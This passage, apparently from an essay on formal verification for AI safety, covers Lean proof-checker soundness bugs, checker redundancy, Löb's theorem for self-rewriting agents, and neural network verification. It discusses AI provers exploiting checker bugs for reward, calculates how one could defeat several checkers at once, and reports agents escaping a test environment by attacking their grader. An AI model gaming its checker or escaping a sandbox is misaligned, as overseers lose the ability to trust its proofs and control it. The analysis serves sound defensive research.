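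Kleppmann expected the difficulty to move to the specification. He still counted this as progress, because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand. That is true of a kernel or a sorting routine, whose designers know what it should do, but for Friendliness the specification may well be harder than the proof.

Tegmark would avoid part of this difficulty by not deploying the most powerful neural networks. People would instead use the networks to discover algorithms and write them out as verified software. Tegmark argues that if someone discovers a better way to fly a rocket to the space station, we should ask them to code it up and then verify the code. The starting state would then be an ordinary program of the kind that provers already handle. The plan works only if a network can express what it has learned as code, and Tegmark conjectures that networks will be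 able to do this for a larger share of what they have learned as they become more intelligent. The talk's only evidence for this is a comparison between cats, which can't code, and humans, who can write down a modest part of what they know. Even if the conjecture is right, someone has to specify each program first. Engineers can do that for a rocket's flight path, but they would still have no specification for a program meant to look after the good of humanity.

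## Making sure the proof checker can be trusted

Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines of Lean, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Nobody will read all of it, so the main reason to believe it is that Lean accepted it. If builders let an AI write the safety proof for their design, their main reason to believe that proof would also be that the checker accepted it.

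### What the kernel does

Most of Lean is software for writing proofs. It translates readable notation into the formal language, searches for proof steps and fills in gaps. Users can extend it with metaprograms, which run while Lean processes a file. None of this software has to be correct, because everything it produces ends up as an expression that the kernel checks. In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof is an expression of that type. The kernel works out the expression's type and compares it with the statement. To do this, it has to decide whether two expressions are equal by definition, for example by calculating that 7 + 3 is 10.

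A bug in the search software wastes time, but a bug in the kernel can let a false theorem through. The worst kind makes the kernel accept a proof of `False`, a statement that has no proof in any consistent theory. One such proof is enough, because every statement follows from `False`. If `bad` is the name of the accepted proof, Lean will also accept this:

```lean
theorem within_limit (inputs : List Input) :
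    (inputs.foldl step start).u ≤ 10 := bad.elim
```

The proof doesn't use the definition of `step`, so it also works for the faulty purchasing agent that fails to clear its approval flag and can spend 1,200 dollars.

A soundness bug doesn't make earlier theorems false, and people writing honest proofs rarely run into one. But an AI trained on whether Lean accepts its proofs earns the same reward for exploiting a bug as for a genuine proof. AI agents have already attacked programs that judge them. Kang and Kim report that when agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test environment in July 2026, they attacked the grader first.

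Lean's designers hoped that a simple kernel would prevent soundness bugs, and for a while it seemed to. Mario Carneiro writes in *Lean4Lean* that nobody reported one in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history. In Lean 4, the developers introduced bugs when they added features to the kernel, mostly for speed, including fast arithmetic on large numbers, nested inductive types and built-in projections.

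### What AI models found in 2026

In July 2026 Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean's official kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026) announced the fix on 22 July. The kernel had failed to check some definitions for leftover local variables, which stand for things a proof assumes only temporarily. To use the bug, an attacker needed a metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already cheat in more direct ways.

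Three days later Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it as issue 14576. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explained what had happened in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

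The bug was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by listing the ways to build its values, as `Input` was for the purchasing agent. It is nested if its definition uses it inside another type, such as a tree whose branches are a list of trees. For nested types, the kernel generates an auxiliary type and checks that instead. Some types have a phantom parameter, which none of their fields mention. The auxiliary type omitted phantom parameters, so the kernel never checked the arguments supplied for them. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the error, but a metaprogram can bypass the front end and send a declaration straight to the kernel.

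nanoda did check that spot. However, it had an unrelated bug in projections, the expressions that take one field out of a structure: it didn't verify that the projection named the right structure. The disproof put exactly such a projection in the place that the official kernel ignored. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it was gone from the current version a week before anyone reported the Lean one. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report.

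The Lean team had a fix ready within an hour and then looked for more bugs. The notes for Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list twelve changes to the kernel and related code. Five of them fix acknowledged soundness bugs, including the two from July.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more bugs, which the company's internal models had found. One was an overflow in the runtime, the support code that manages Lean's memory. The other two were errors in the kernel's logic. The fixes first appeared in Lean 4.33.1 on 21 August, and the release notes for Lean 4.34.0, from 14 September, describe all three.

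The first concerned the test for whether two expressions are equal by definition. The test accepts only equal expressions, but it sometimes fails to recognize that two expressions are equal. It could therefore confirm that $a=b$ and $b=c$ and still miss $a=c$. To save time, the kernel grouped together expressions it had already found equal, so after confirming the first two equalities it would also accept the third. The kernel still accepted only correct equalities, but other parts of it relied on getting the same result each time, and an OpenAI agent used the inconsistency to build two different proofs of `False`.

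The second concerned extracting data from proofs. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. "Some number exists" can be proved using 0 or using 1, so if the number could be extracted from the proof, 0 would equal 1. The kernel therefore forbids this kind of extraction for propositions. But when it couldn't determine whether something was a proposition, it treated it as if it were not one, instead of rejecting the expression.

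False proofs can also come from bugs outside the kernel. Trail of Bits, a security company, used GPT-5.6 to find a one-line "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that relies on `native_decide`. This command compiles a calculation, runs it and accepts the result as true, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. By Lean's logical definition, a one-byte slice taken from far past the end of a text is empty, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Lean could therefore prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Listing the axioms the proof uses shows an extra one from `native_decide`, alongside the three standard ones.

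Even the kernel depends on outside software. Lean's official releases switched to a newer version of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, in version 4.33.1 because bugs in older versions of GMP could make Lean accept incorrect results. The portable Linux release had been using one of those older versions.

### Keeping the prover away from the kernel

The simplest precaution is to stop the prover's code from running in the same process as the checker. Lean's recommended tool for untrusted proofs, comparator, does this. The builders write one file containing the statement, and the prover supplies another containing the proof. According to the copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, comparator builds each file in a sandbox and exports the result as data. It then checks that every definition the statement depends on is the same in both files and that the proof uses only permitted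 axioms. Finally, it uses the kernel to check the exported proof.

For the purchasing agent, this would stop a prover from quietly replacing `step` with a function that never spends anything. It would also have stopped Hulin's bug, and it rejects the Fermat proof unless the builders have permitted the extra axiom. It did not stop the Collatz exploit, because the bad expression is still present after the export. Two of the five soundness bugs in the August list were of this kind.

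### Why a second checker may add little

The obvious protection against an error in the kernel is to run the proof through another one. Suppose each of two checkers accepts one in 1,000 of the wrong proofs it receives. If their errors are independent, only one wrong proof in a million gets past both. In general,

$$P(A\text{ and }B\text{ accept})=P(A\text{ accepts})\cdot P(B\text{ accepts}\mid A\text{ accepts}).$$

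If the second checker also accepts a tenth of the wrong proofs that the first accepts, one wrong proof in 10,000 gets past both, a hundred times as many as if their errors were independent. If the second checker has all the same errors as the first, running it doesn't lower the rate at all.

Different programmers working on the same difficult rules tend to make the same mistakes. The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that compares checkers, tested 36 of them on 97 invalid proofs in late November 2026. Nine accepted at least one. The checker nanoclo accepted two and lazylean accepted three. If their errors were independent, we would expect them to share about 0.06 errors ($2\times3/97$). But lazylean accepted both of the proofs that nanoclo did, so running it as well would have caught neither. Six checkers accepted the same invalid proof. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97, but they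 might still accept an exploit that nobody has yet added to the tests.

It is hard to tell in advance which checkers will share a bug. The Arena's page *Checker "lean4lean"* describes Carneiro's checker lean4lean as not really independent, because it follows the official kernel's code so closely. It had the phantom-parameter bug too, while nanoda did not. But nanoda accepted the false proof that used the proposition bug, and the Lean team believes lean4lean was unaffected by that one. If so, running up-to-date versions of nanoda and lean4lean together would have caught both bugs.

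These rates assume that wrong proofs arrive at random. A prover that searches for errors needs only one wrong proof to pass, and even if each has a one-in-a-million chance, a million independent attempts give it a 63% chance of success. It can do better by finding a bug in each checker separately and then combining them. If each bug takes about 1,000 attempts to find, the prover needs about 2,000 attempts in total instead of a million. A third checker would then add only about 1,000 attempts, whereas it would multiply the number by 1,000 if the checkers had to be fooled independently by chance.

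The Collatz file shows that one proof can exploit bugs in both checkers. This was unusually easy there because the official kernel's bug left a place where the prover could put anything, including something that would fool nanoda. If each bug required its own particular expression, it might not be possible to exploit both in one proof. De Moura concluded that an independent kernel still helps, since the attacker needed two distinct bugs, but that users have to keep both checkers current. Users also have to turn on the second checker, because nanoda is off in the sample settings that Reservoir, Lean's package registry, shows for comparator.

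### Re-checking old proofs

Builders should record the exact version of each checker that accepted a proof, and keep the exported proof so that later versions can check it again. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026), a security advisory, Jonathan Brossard recommends re-checking existing proofs on the repaired kernel wherever security depends on them. Re-checking takes little computing time. By the Arena's measurements, the official kernel checks all of Lean's mathematical library in about 34 minutes of processor time, and the fastest independent checker takes about one minute.

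"Version 4.32.2 or later" would be a poor rule because it would allow the test release 4.33.0-rc1. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844*, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, 4.32.2 contains the fix for the Collatz bug, but 4.33.0-rc1 does not.

An AI's builders should run the latest checkers on the proof just before they switch the AI on. Re-checking afterwards could reveal that the proof had exploited a bug in the earlier checkers, but by then the AI would already have been running.

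### Checkers with a proof of their own

Carneiro compares three ways to find soundness bugs: testing, writing a second checker, and proving the checker correct. Testing is best at catching frequent errors, but soundness bugs are rare and tend to occur in cases the developer never considered. A proof would cover those cases too, so he wrote his checker, lean4lean, in Lean itself, where he can state and prove theorems about its code. Lean4lean can check all of Lean's mathematical library and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel.

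The proof is far from finished, but Carneiro has verified parts of the checker, and the work has already exposed one soundness bug in the official kernel. The largest gap in the theory is inductive types, where the Collatz exploit also occurred.

Other researchers have completed a soundness proof for a proof checker that uses a simpler logic. Their checker, Candle, is a version of HOL Light, an established proof assistant based on higher-order logic. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* describes the proof that every fact Candle exports is valid in higher-order logic. The proof covers the machine code that runs, so users don't have to trust a compiler either. Kumar, who published the Collatz file, is one of Candle's developers.

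The proof about Candle also had to be checked. Abrahamsson, Myreen and their colleagues did all of this work in another proof assistant, HOL4, as they explain in *Candle*. A bug in HOL4 could in principle have let a faulty proof through. But HOL4 only had to check proofs by people who were trying to get Candle right, whereas Candle can then check any number of proofs from an AI looking for flaws in the checker. That is a large gain, though it still requires trusting HOL4. Someone with a Lean proof would have to translate it into higher-order logic before Candle could check it.

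### Whether the theory itself is consistent

Even a perfect kernel guarantees only that a proof follows the rules of the theory, and those rules might contradict each other. Kang and Kim distinguish a theory that proves something false from a checker that has bugs, since either problem can occur without the other.

If a consistent theory proves a statement such as "the agent never overspends", the statement is true, but a consistent theory can prove a false statement about what the agent will eventually do. The contradiction-hunting agent, for example, pays out only if it finds a contradiction in a theory $T$, so it never pays if $T$ is consistent. In that case, adding the false axiom "$T$ is inconsistent" to $T$ gives another consistent theory, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem $T$ can't refute the axiom. But the enlarged theory proves that the agent will eventually pay, which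 is false. A firm that wants a guarantee that its agent will eventually buy everything it has approved therefore can't rely on the theory's consistency alone.

Gödel's theorem also means that Lean's theory, if consistent, can't prove its own consistency. Carneiro's earlier work proved that Lean 3's theory is consistent if the standard axioms of set theory remain consistent after adding any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that the standard axioms can't prove they exist. Lean 4 changed the theory, mainly through nested inductive types and a new rule for when two structures are equal, so Carneiro's proof no longer applies directly. Later work by Ullrich covers some of the changes. *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*, the abstract of a January 2026 POPL talk, reports that nobody had yet formalised a soundness proof for Lean's theory. More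 work could close this gap without conflicting with Gödel's theorem, because the proof would assume a stronger theory.

In practice, the theory is a much smaller worry than the kernel. De Moura classed the Collatz bug as an implementation error, and the other 2026 fixes in Lean also corrected code. Many safety proofs don't need such a strong theory. The spending-limit proof uses only addition, comparison and induction, so someone could redo it in Peano arithmetic, the basic theory of whole numbers, which standard set theory proves consistent. Gödel's theorem is a more serious obstacle for an AI that has to approve its own successors, because the AI would need to trust proofs in the same theory it uses itself.

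## Extending the proof to an AI that rewrites itself

The theorem about the purchasing agent covers everything `step` can do and nothing else. Suppose the firm adds an "update" input that replaces `step` with new code. The agent starts within its limit, but after one update it could be running code with no limit. Any AI that can rewrite itself has this problem, so a theorem about its starting state has to cover every version that could develop from it.

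The usual proposal is to have the AI install a new version of itself only after proving that the new version keeps the invariant. The new version has to do the same before it installs another. This looks like the induction that established the spending limit, with whole versions of the program in place of single steps.

In one simple case, a safety proof can be extended to a system that rewrites itself. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) describes an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an update. The system could demand a proof that the update is safe until the next replacement, and also check that the update leaves the replacement code, including the proof checker, unchanged. The builders then have to establish only once that the checker is sound and that its theorems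 are true. Problems arise when an update may also change the replacement code.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a design for a machine that can rewrite all of its code, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

Its program has two parts. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, starting from six groups of axioms:

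- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory. One example states that the instruction pointer goes up by one unless the program jumps elsewhere.
- Reward axioms specify which inputs count as reward and what computation and actions cost.
- Environment axioms contain whatever the builders know about how the world responds, for instance a set of possible probability distributions.
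- Uncertainty axioms supply the standard rules of arithmetic, probability and statistics.
- Initial state axioms give the contents of memory at the start, including the program itself. This isn't circular, since a program can contain a full description of itself, just as some programs print their own code.
- Utility axioms define what the machine should maximise, typically the expected sum of its future rewards.

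The searcher runs short programs that write proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. With ten possible instructions, a program of five instructions gets one hundred-thousandth of the time. If that program needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, the machine will have the proof within about 270 million steps. These programs can extend a proof only in approved ways, such as adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording what a part of memory contains at a given moment, so they can't add a false step.

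They can also propose a rewrite, which Schmidhuber calls a switchprog. The machine runs it only after proving a target theorem of the form

$$u(\text{run the switchprog at time } t_1)\;>\;u(\text{keep searching at time } t_1),$$

where $u$ is the expected utility. The time $t_1$ lies slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. "Keep searching" includes every better rewrite that the machine might find later. Schmidhuber uses this to prove that whenever the machine rewrites itself, doing so has higher utility than waiting for an alternative. The machine may even replace its utility function, but only if the old one ranks the replacement as an improvement.

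People often asked Schmidhuber what stops later rewrites from being destructive. He answers that the target theorem compares the machine's whole future with and without the rewrite, so it already accounts for every later change the rewritten machine will make to itself.

The optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still describe the machine's surroundings wrongly. The machine also protects only its utility. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which it would collect the most reward by repeating one "pleasure center-activating" action forever, and might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, to do so faster. This closely resembles Yudkowsky's AI with the internal counter.

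### How Löb's theorem gets in the way

Schmidhuber explains what a target theorem would establish, but a separate question is whether the machine can prove one about a successor that also acts on proofs. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an obstacle to such a proof in 2013.

Let $T$ be the theory in which the purchasing agent proves things, and write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". Let $\text{Safe}(b)$ mean that action $b$ never leads to overspending. The first version, $A_1$, takes an action only after proving in $T$ that it is safe. $A_2$ follows the same rule with the same theory but finds proofs much faster. Installing $A_2$ is itself an action, so $A_1$ has to prove that it is safe. The natural argument runs as follows:

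1. If $A_2$ takes action $b$, then $\Box\,\text{Safe}(b)$. (This follows from $A_2$'s code.)
2. If $\Box\,\text{Safe}(b)$, then $\text{Safe}(b)$.
3. So if $A_2$ takes action $b$, then $\text{Safe}(b)$.
4. So installing $A_2$ is safe.

$A_1$ needs line 2 for every possible $b$, because it can't work out in advance what $A_2$ will do. If it could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail, it would already be as smart as the successor. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this the Vingean principle in the abstract reproduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015).

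Line 2 seems harmless, since it only expresses the idea that whatever $T$ proves is true. But Löb's theorem severely limits where $T$ can prove it:

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } \Box\varphi\to\varphi,\ \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi.$$

This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$, and add "not $\varphi$" to $T$ as an axiom. The enlarged theory then proves that $T$ has no proof of $\varphi$. Any contradiction in the enlarged theory would give a proof of $\varphi$ in $T$, so the enlarged theory in effect proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent, and therefore $T$ proves $\varphi$.

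Now let $b$ be "pay 5,000 dollars at once". If $A_1$ can prove line 2 for every action, the argument continues:

5. $T$ proves $\Box\,\text{Safe}(b)\to\text{Safe}(b)$ for this payment.
6. By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves that the payment is safe.
7. $T$ also proves that the payment is unsafe, because 5,000 is more than 1,000.
8. So $T$ is inconsistent.

A consistent $T$ therefore can't prove line 2 for every action, so $A_1$ never installs $A_2$, even though both follow the same rule.

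The Gödel machine faces a version of this problem. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher is worthwhile. The obvious argument is that the machine would find rewrites sooner, but that is an advantage only if the rewrites are good. The machine can't use this argument because it would have to prove that future rewrites are good knowing only that they will have been proved so from its own axioms. It may have another argument, for instance that the change leaves more time for the part that earns rewards.

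Real computers read only proofs of limited length, but this only partly avoids the problem. For any particular limit, $T$ can prove line 2 by checking every proof up to that length, but the number of proofs grows exponentially with the limit. A single argument covering all limits would be far shorter. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) applies to such an argument because it proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length.

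### What the remedies cost

In 2005 Yudkowsky allowed the AI's proof to depend on an assumption such as the consistency of Peano arithmetic. For the spending limit, this seems to solve the problem, since $T$ can prove that if $T$ is consistent, then any payment $T$ proves safe really is safe. $A_1$ could use $T$ plus the axiom "$T$ is consistent". But if $A_2$ follows the same rule, it uses the stronger theory too, and $A_1$ would have to assume that this theory is also consistent.

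The agent can get around this by giving each successor a weaker theory. Let $T_0$ be $T$, and let $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ plus the axiom that $T_n$ is consistent. An agent using $T_5$ can justify a successor that uses $T_4$, which can justify one that uses $T_3$, and so on. After five rewrites the agent uses $T_0$ and can't justify another successor of this kind. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes the same restriction, that each agent can prove its successor's theory consistent only if that theory is weaker than its own.

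The builders could start a billion levels up, since they can define all the levels in a few lines, so running out may not be a practical problem. But they have to choose the number of levels in advance, and every improved version reasons in a weaker theory than the version it replaced.

Parametric polymorphism replaces the fixed number with a variable, so that every version can use the same rule. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a related idea they call model polymorphism in the proof assistant HOL4. They began with a plain reflection principle, a theorem of the form "if HOL proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$". HOL can't prove this about itself without an extra assumption, so they assumed that an inaccessible cardinal exists. This gave them a model of HOL inside HOL, and they wrote about 1,800 lines of code that automatically shows that a statement means the same inside the model as outside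 it. Whatever HOL proves is true in the model, so it is also true outside it.

Plain reflection works only once, because the outer proof assumes an inaccessible cardinal and the inner proof, the one being trusted, is not allowed to. If the inner proof may also assume one, the outer proof needs two, one larger than the other.

To get around this, let $C(t)$ stand for the assumption that there are $t$ nested inaccessible cardinals, and let $\text{Safe}(t,v)$ mean that version $v$, together with any updates it permits, behaves safely for $t$ updates. Fallenstein and Kumar proved, for every $v$:

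$$\text{if HOL proves } \forall t\,\big(C(t)\to\text{Safe}(t,v)\big),\ \text{ then } \forall t\,\big(C(t+1)\to\text{Safe}(t,v)\big).$$

Suppose the operating system installs an update $v$ only when it has a proof of the first statement. The original system is safe for $t+1$ updates only if whatever it installs is safe for $t$. The principle guarantees this if we assume $C(t+1)$. So the original system satisfies "for all $t$, if $C(t+1)$ then safe for $t+1$ updates", the same condition it imposes on its successors. Ordinary verification covers the case of zero updates. Each installation reduces both the number of cardinals and the number of remaining updates by one, so no version needs a weaker theory than the one before.

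The builders still have to assume $C(t)$ for every $t$. Set theory with a Mahlo cardinal, which has as many inaccessible cardinals below it as its own size, provides a model in which all these assumptions hold. Set theorists use that axiom fairly often, but it is much stronger than a spending limit should require. Builders content with a weaker logic could assume much less. If they use Peano arithmetic, ordinary set theory already proves the corresponding assumptions.

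Fallenstein had worried that working only on the theory would leave researchers with a poor sense of where the engineering difficulties lie. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the most important difficulty in implementing the idea came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets one definition apply to many types, and the earlier theoretical work had given no reason to expect it.

Counting updates works for safety properties, because any violation happens at some particular update, but it doesn't work for a task that the agent must eventually complete. Suppose the firm wants its agent to order a new boiler at some point, and the agent can either order it today or leave the decision to tomorrow's version. If the agent could assume that whatever its successor proves is true, it could reason that tomorrow's version will delay only after proving that someone will eventually order the boiler, so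 waiting is harmless. If every version reasons this way, no version orders the boiler. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, call this the procrastination paradox. An agent needs enough confidence in its own proofs to improve itself, but not so much that it can prove a task will get done when it won't.

### Milawa replaces its own checker

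Jared Davis built a program that does replace its own proof checker, repeatedly, and with proofs. Milawa is a theorem prover whose original checker accepts only proofs that spell out every elementary step. A command called `switch` replaces this checker with a new one. As Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, explain, the user must first prove a "fidelity claim", and the current checker has to accept the proof. Write $\Box_1\varphi$ for "the original checker accepts some proof of $\varphi$" and $\Box_{\text{new}}\varphi$ for the same statement about the new checker. The claim is then

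$$\Box_{\text{new}}\varphi\to\Box_1\varphi\quad\text{for every formula }\varphi.$$

The new checker can take larger steps. For example, it gets from "A or B" to "B or A" in one step, while the original checker needs two (it introduces "not A or A", then combines that with "A or B"). Another of the new rules replaces eight original steps. To justify a rule like this, Davis wrote a function that expands each use of it into original steps, and proved that the expansion always works. Once Milawa has checked that proof, nobody has to carry out the expansion again.

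Davis had hoped to go straight from the original checker to the full theorem prover, but the fidelity proof was too large to write out in elementary steps, so he went through eleven levels. The proof for Level 2 alone involves 4,188 theorems and takes up 1.7 gigabytes, and the complete set has 13,563 theorems. The higher levels make later proofs easier to check. In one test, writing a moderately difficult proof in elementary steps failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory. Checking the same proof took almost nine hours at Level 2 and less than three minutes at Level 11.

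Löb's theorem doesn't block any of this, because the fidelity claim has provability on both sides of the arrow. It relates what two programs can prove and doesn't assert that $\varphi$ is true. If the original checker can't prove a falsehood, neither can any of its replacements. The drawback is that Milawa never gains a theorem. Level 11 finds and checks proofs much faster, but everything it accepts already had a proof at Level 1, even if that proof is too long for any computer to write down.

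Davis and Myreen used a separate system, HOL4, to prove that whatever Milawa proves is true. They showed that Milawa's logic is sound, that its original 1,700-line kernel follows the logic, and that the machine code running the kernel executes it correctly. They had to trust HOL4 only for the original version, because the fidelity claims cover later versions.

In a talk on the project, *A “Self-Verifying” Theorem Prover*, Davis (2009) points out that people who rely on the finished prover also have to trust the statement of the fidelity claim. They don't have to read the much longer definition of the new prover. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest a version of HOL that would let the new checker prove additional theorems, provided someone first proved that it accepts only true statements. That proof would need reflection, which requires the stronger assumptions that Milawa avoids.

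### Why an agent that acts needs more

If the purchasing agent copied Milawa, it could prove that its successor makes a payment only if $T$ proves that the payment is safe. Löb's theorem allows this proof, since the statement proved is line 1 of the earlier argument. But the firm wants the successor not to overspend, and to prove that before installing it, the agent still needs line 2.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) draws the same distinction between thinking and acting. The problem is manageable if the second agent may only think, serving the first as a theorem-proving assistant, but if it may also act, the first has to endorse in advance every judgement the second might make. Keeping a self-modifying AI to the easier case could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

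But the builders can supply line 2 themselves. They could program the agent so that every version must produce a proof in $T$ before it acts and may install only successors that provably keep this whole rule. Working outside the agent, they could then prove that if $T$ is consistent, no version ever overspends. No version has to prove that $T$ is consistent, because it only has to prove that its successors follow the rule, not that the rule leads to good results. The theorem has the conditional form that Yudkowsky accepted in 2005.

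This gives up some of what made the Gödel machine attractive, because the agent can't move to a stronger theory or replace the rule with a better one. A commenter on the post *seeking collaborators*, about research on tiling agents, argued for a similar compromise, in which the learning algorithm has some "fixed meta level" and everything below it can become very powerful. The commenter thought the full obstacle was important for an AI that improves itself all the way to superintelligence, but added a lot of difficulty for anything less. The compromise seems right for the purchasing agent, whose every action has a short proof. It would severely restrict an AI that acts mostly on evidence, since hardly any of its actions would have a proof of safety. MIRI conceded that real agents are unlikely to act entirely on formal proofs, but studied proof-based agents because they were the best available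 model of abstract reasoning about a successor.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* raises a more basic objection, that an agent's proofs about its environment are no more trustworthy than statistics because they depend on assumed probabilities, including the probability that its own memory is reliable. This is a good objection to the Gödel machine, whose target theorem is about future rewards from the environment. It is weaker against an invariant about how the AI chooses its actions, though even that depends on reliable memory.

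### Work since 2024

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) avoids the obstacle by weakening the logic of belief. Deriving Löb's theorem requires introspection, the principle that an agent which believes something also believes that it believes it. The paper constructs a logic without this principle for belief, on the grounds that a cautious agent shouldn't be so sure of its own beliefs, and Löb's theorem no longer follows. But an agent that acts on proofs in a fixed theory $T$ can't drop the principle. If $T$ contains ordinary arithmetic and proves a statement, then $T$ also proves that the statement is provable in $T$, because checking a proof is just a calculation. The new logic might suit an agent whose beliefs come from somewhere other than formal proof.

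Researchers have also returned to agents that maximise expected utility, the case Yudkowsky and his colleagues left unsolved. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of unsigned working notes, builds on a 2025 result that assumes the agent knows exactly which option its future self will judge best. The notes allow this knowledge to be wrong by an amount $\varepsilon$. The error carries over to the final result without growing, so the agent should never expect to gain more than about $\varepsilon$ by modifying itself in a way the theory rules out. This still doesn't guarantee that the agent preserves its way of choosing. The error is a permanent obstacle unless it shrinks towards zero as the agent learns, whatever changes the agent makes to itself. The notes treat this shrinking as a further assumption.

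Current systems that rewrite themselves do not use proofs. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes the Gödel machine as infeasible to implement until language-model agents arrived. The best-known attempt since then, the Darwin Gödel Machine, replaces the proof requirement with empirical validation. According to *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), the system keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round it selects some of them as parents, has them modify their own code, adds successful offspring to the archive and discards the rest.

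An archive provides some protection against accumulating errors, because a bad change spoils only one branch. But it protects only against bad changes the tests detect, and a test of coding ability won't detect that an agent has dropped its spending limit. The process that maintains the archive and selects the parents was fixed, so the builders could in principle have proved something about it, as with the replacement code in the operating system. The paper leaves making this process modifiable to future work.

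Later systems take up parts of that work. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants. This approximates the Gödel machine's target theorem, which also had to count the value of later rewrites, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates that value from experience. The survey also covers Gödel Agent, which rewrites its own code while running. Gödel Agent and the 2026 system Hyperagents also make the procedure for modifying the agent editable, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* credits them with better performance across several domains. A proof about either system would have to cover changes to that procedure, and checking that the replacement code is unchanged would no longer help.

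## When the starting state is a trained neural network

Until now the purchasing agent has been a program whose author could explain every line, and Yudkowsky pictured the AI of 2005 in the same way. Today's strongest AI systems are neural networks. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusted until the outputs were good. The code that runs the network is short and contains almost nothing about what the network will do. To prove a theorem about the training program, verifiers would have to predict what training will produce, so they work on the finished network instead. Any further training changes the weights, so the network then needs a new proof.

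### Proving where the outputs can go

The usual theorem about a network $f$ has the form

$$\forall x\in X:\; f(x)\in Y,$$

where $X$ is a region of inputs and $Y$ a region of outputs. For an image classifier, $X$ might contain every picture that differs only slightly from one photograph of a stop sign, and $Y$ the outputs that rank "stop sign" first.

Suppose the firm trains a tiny network to approve purchases. It reads the amount used, $u$, and the cost, $c$, in units of 100 dollars, and approves if its output $y$ is positive. It has two neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero:

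$$h_1=\max(0,\,u+c-10),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,u-c-7),\qquad y=1-4h_1+4h_2.$$

The first neuron measures how far a purchase would exceed the limit. The second has no obvious purpose, which is common in trained networks. The firm wants to prove that the network refuses every purchase with $u$ between 9 and 10 and $c$ between 2 and 3, since all of them would exceed the limit.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Here $u+c-10$ lies between 1 and 3, so $h_1$ does too. $u-c-7$ lies between −1 and 1, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at most $1-4+4=1$, which is above zero, so the method proves nothing. This bound is too high because it combines the smallest $h_1$, which requires $u=9$, with the largest $h_2$, which requires $u=10$. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns of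 "stupid mistakes" from overestimates like this, though such methods often work well in practice.

Better verifiers keep track of how each bound depends on the inputs. In this region $h_2$ never rises above the straight line $(u-c-6)/2$, so

$$y\;\le\;1-4(u+c-10)+2(u-c-6)\;=\;29-2u-6c\;\le\;-1,$$

and the network provably refuses. If the bound had still been too loose, the verifier could have split the region at $u-c=7$, where the second neuron switches on. On each side the network is a plain linear formula, and the true maximum turns out to be −3. Each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases, which is why large networks are hard.

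The theorem covers only the chosen region. At $u=10$ and $c=1$, the neurons give 1 and 2, the output is 5, and the network approves a purchase that takes spending to 1,100 dollars.

### How far the verifiers have got

In 2017 researchers tried to verify 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has only 300 neurons and five inputs. The runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In a July 2026 verification competition, three tools settled all 186 questions about these networks, with less than two minutes allowed per question (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

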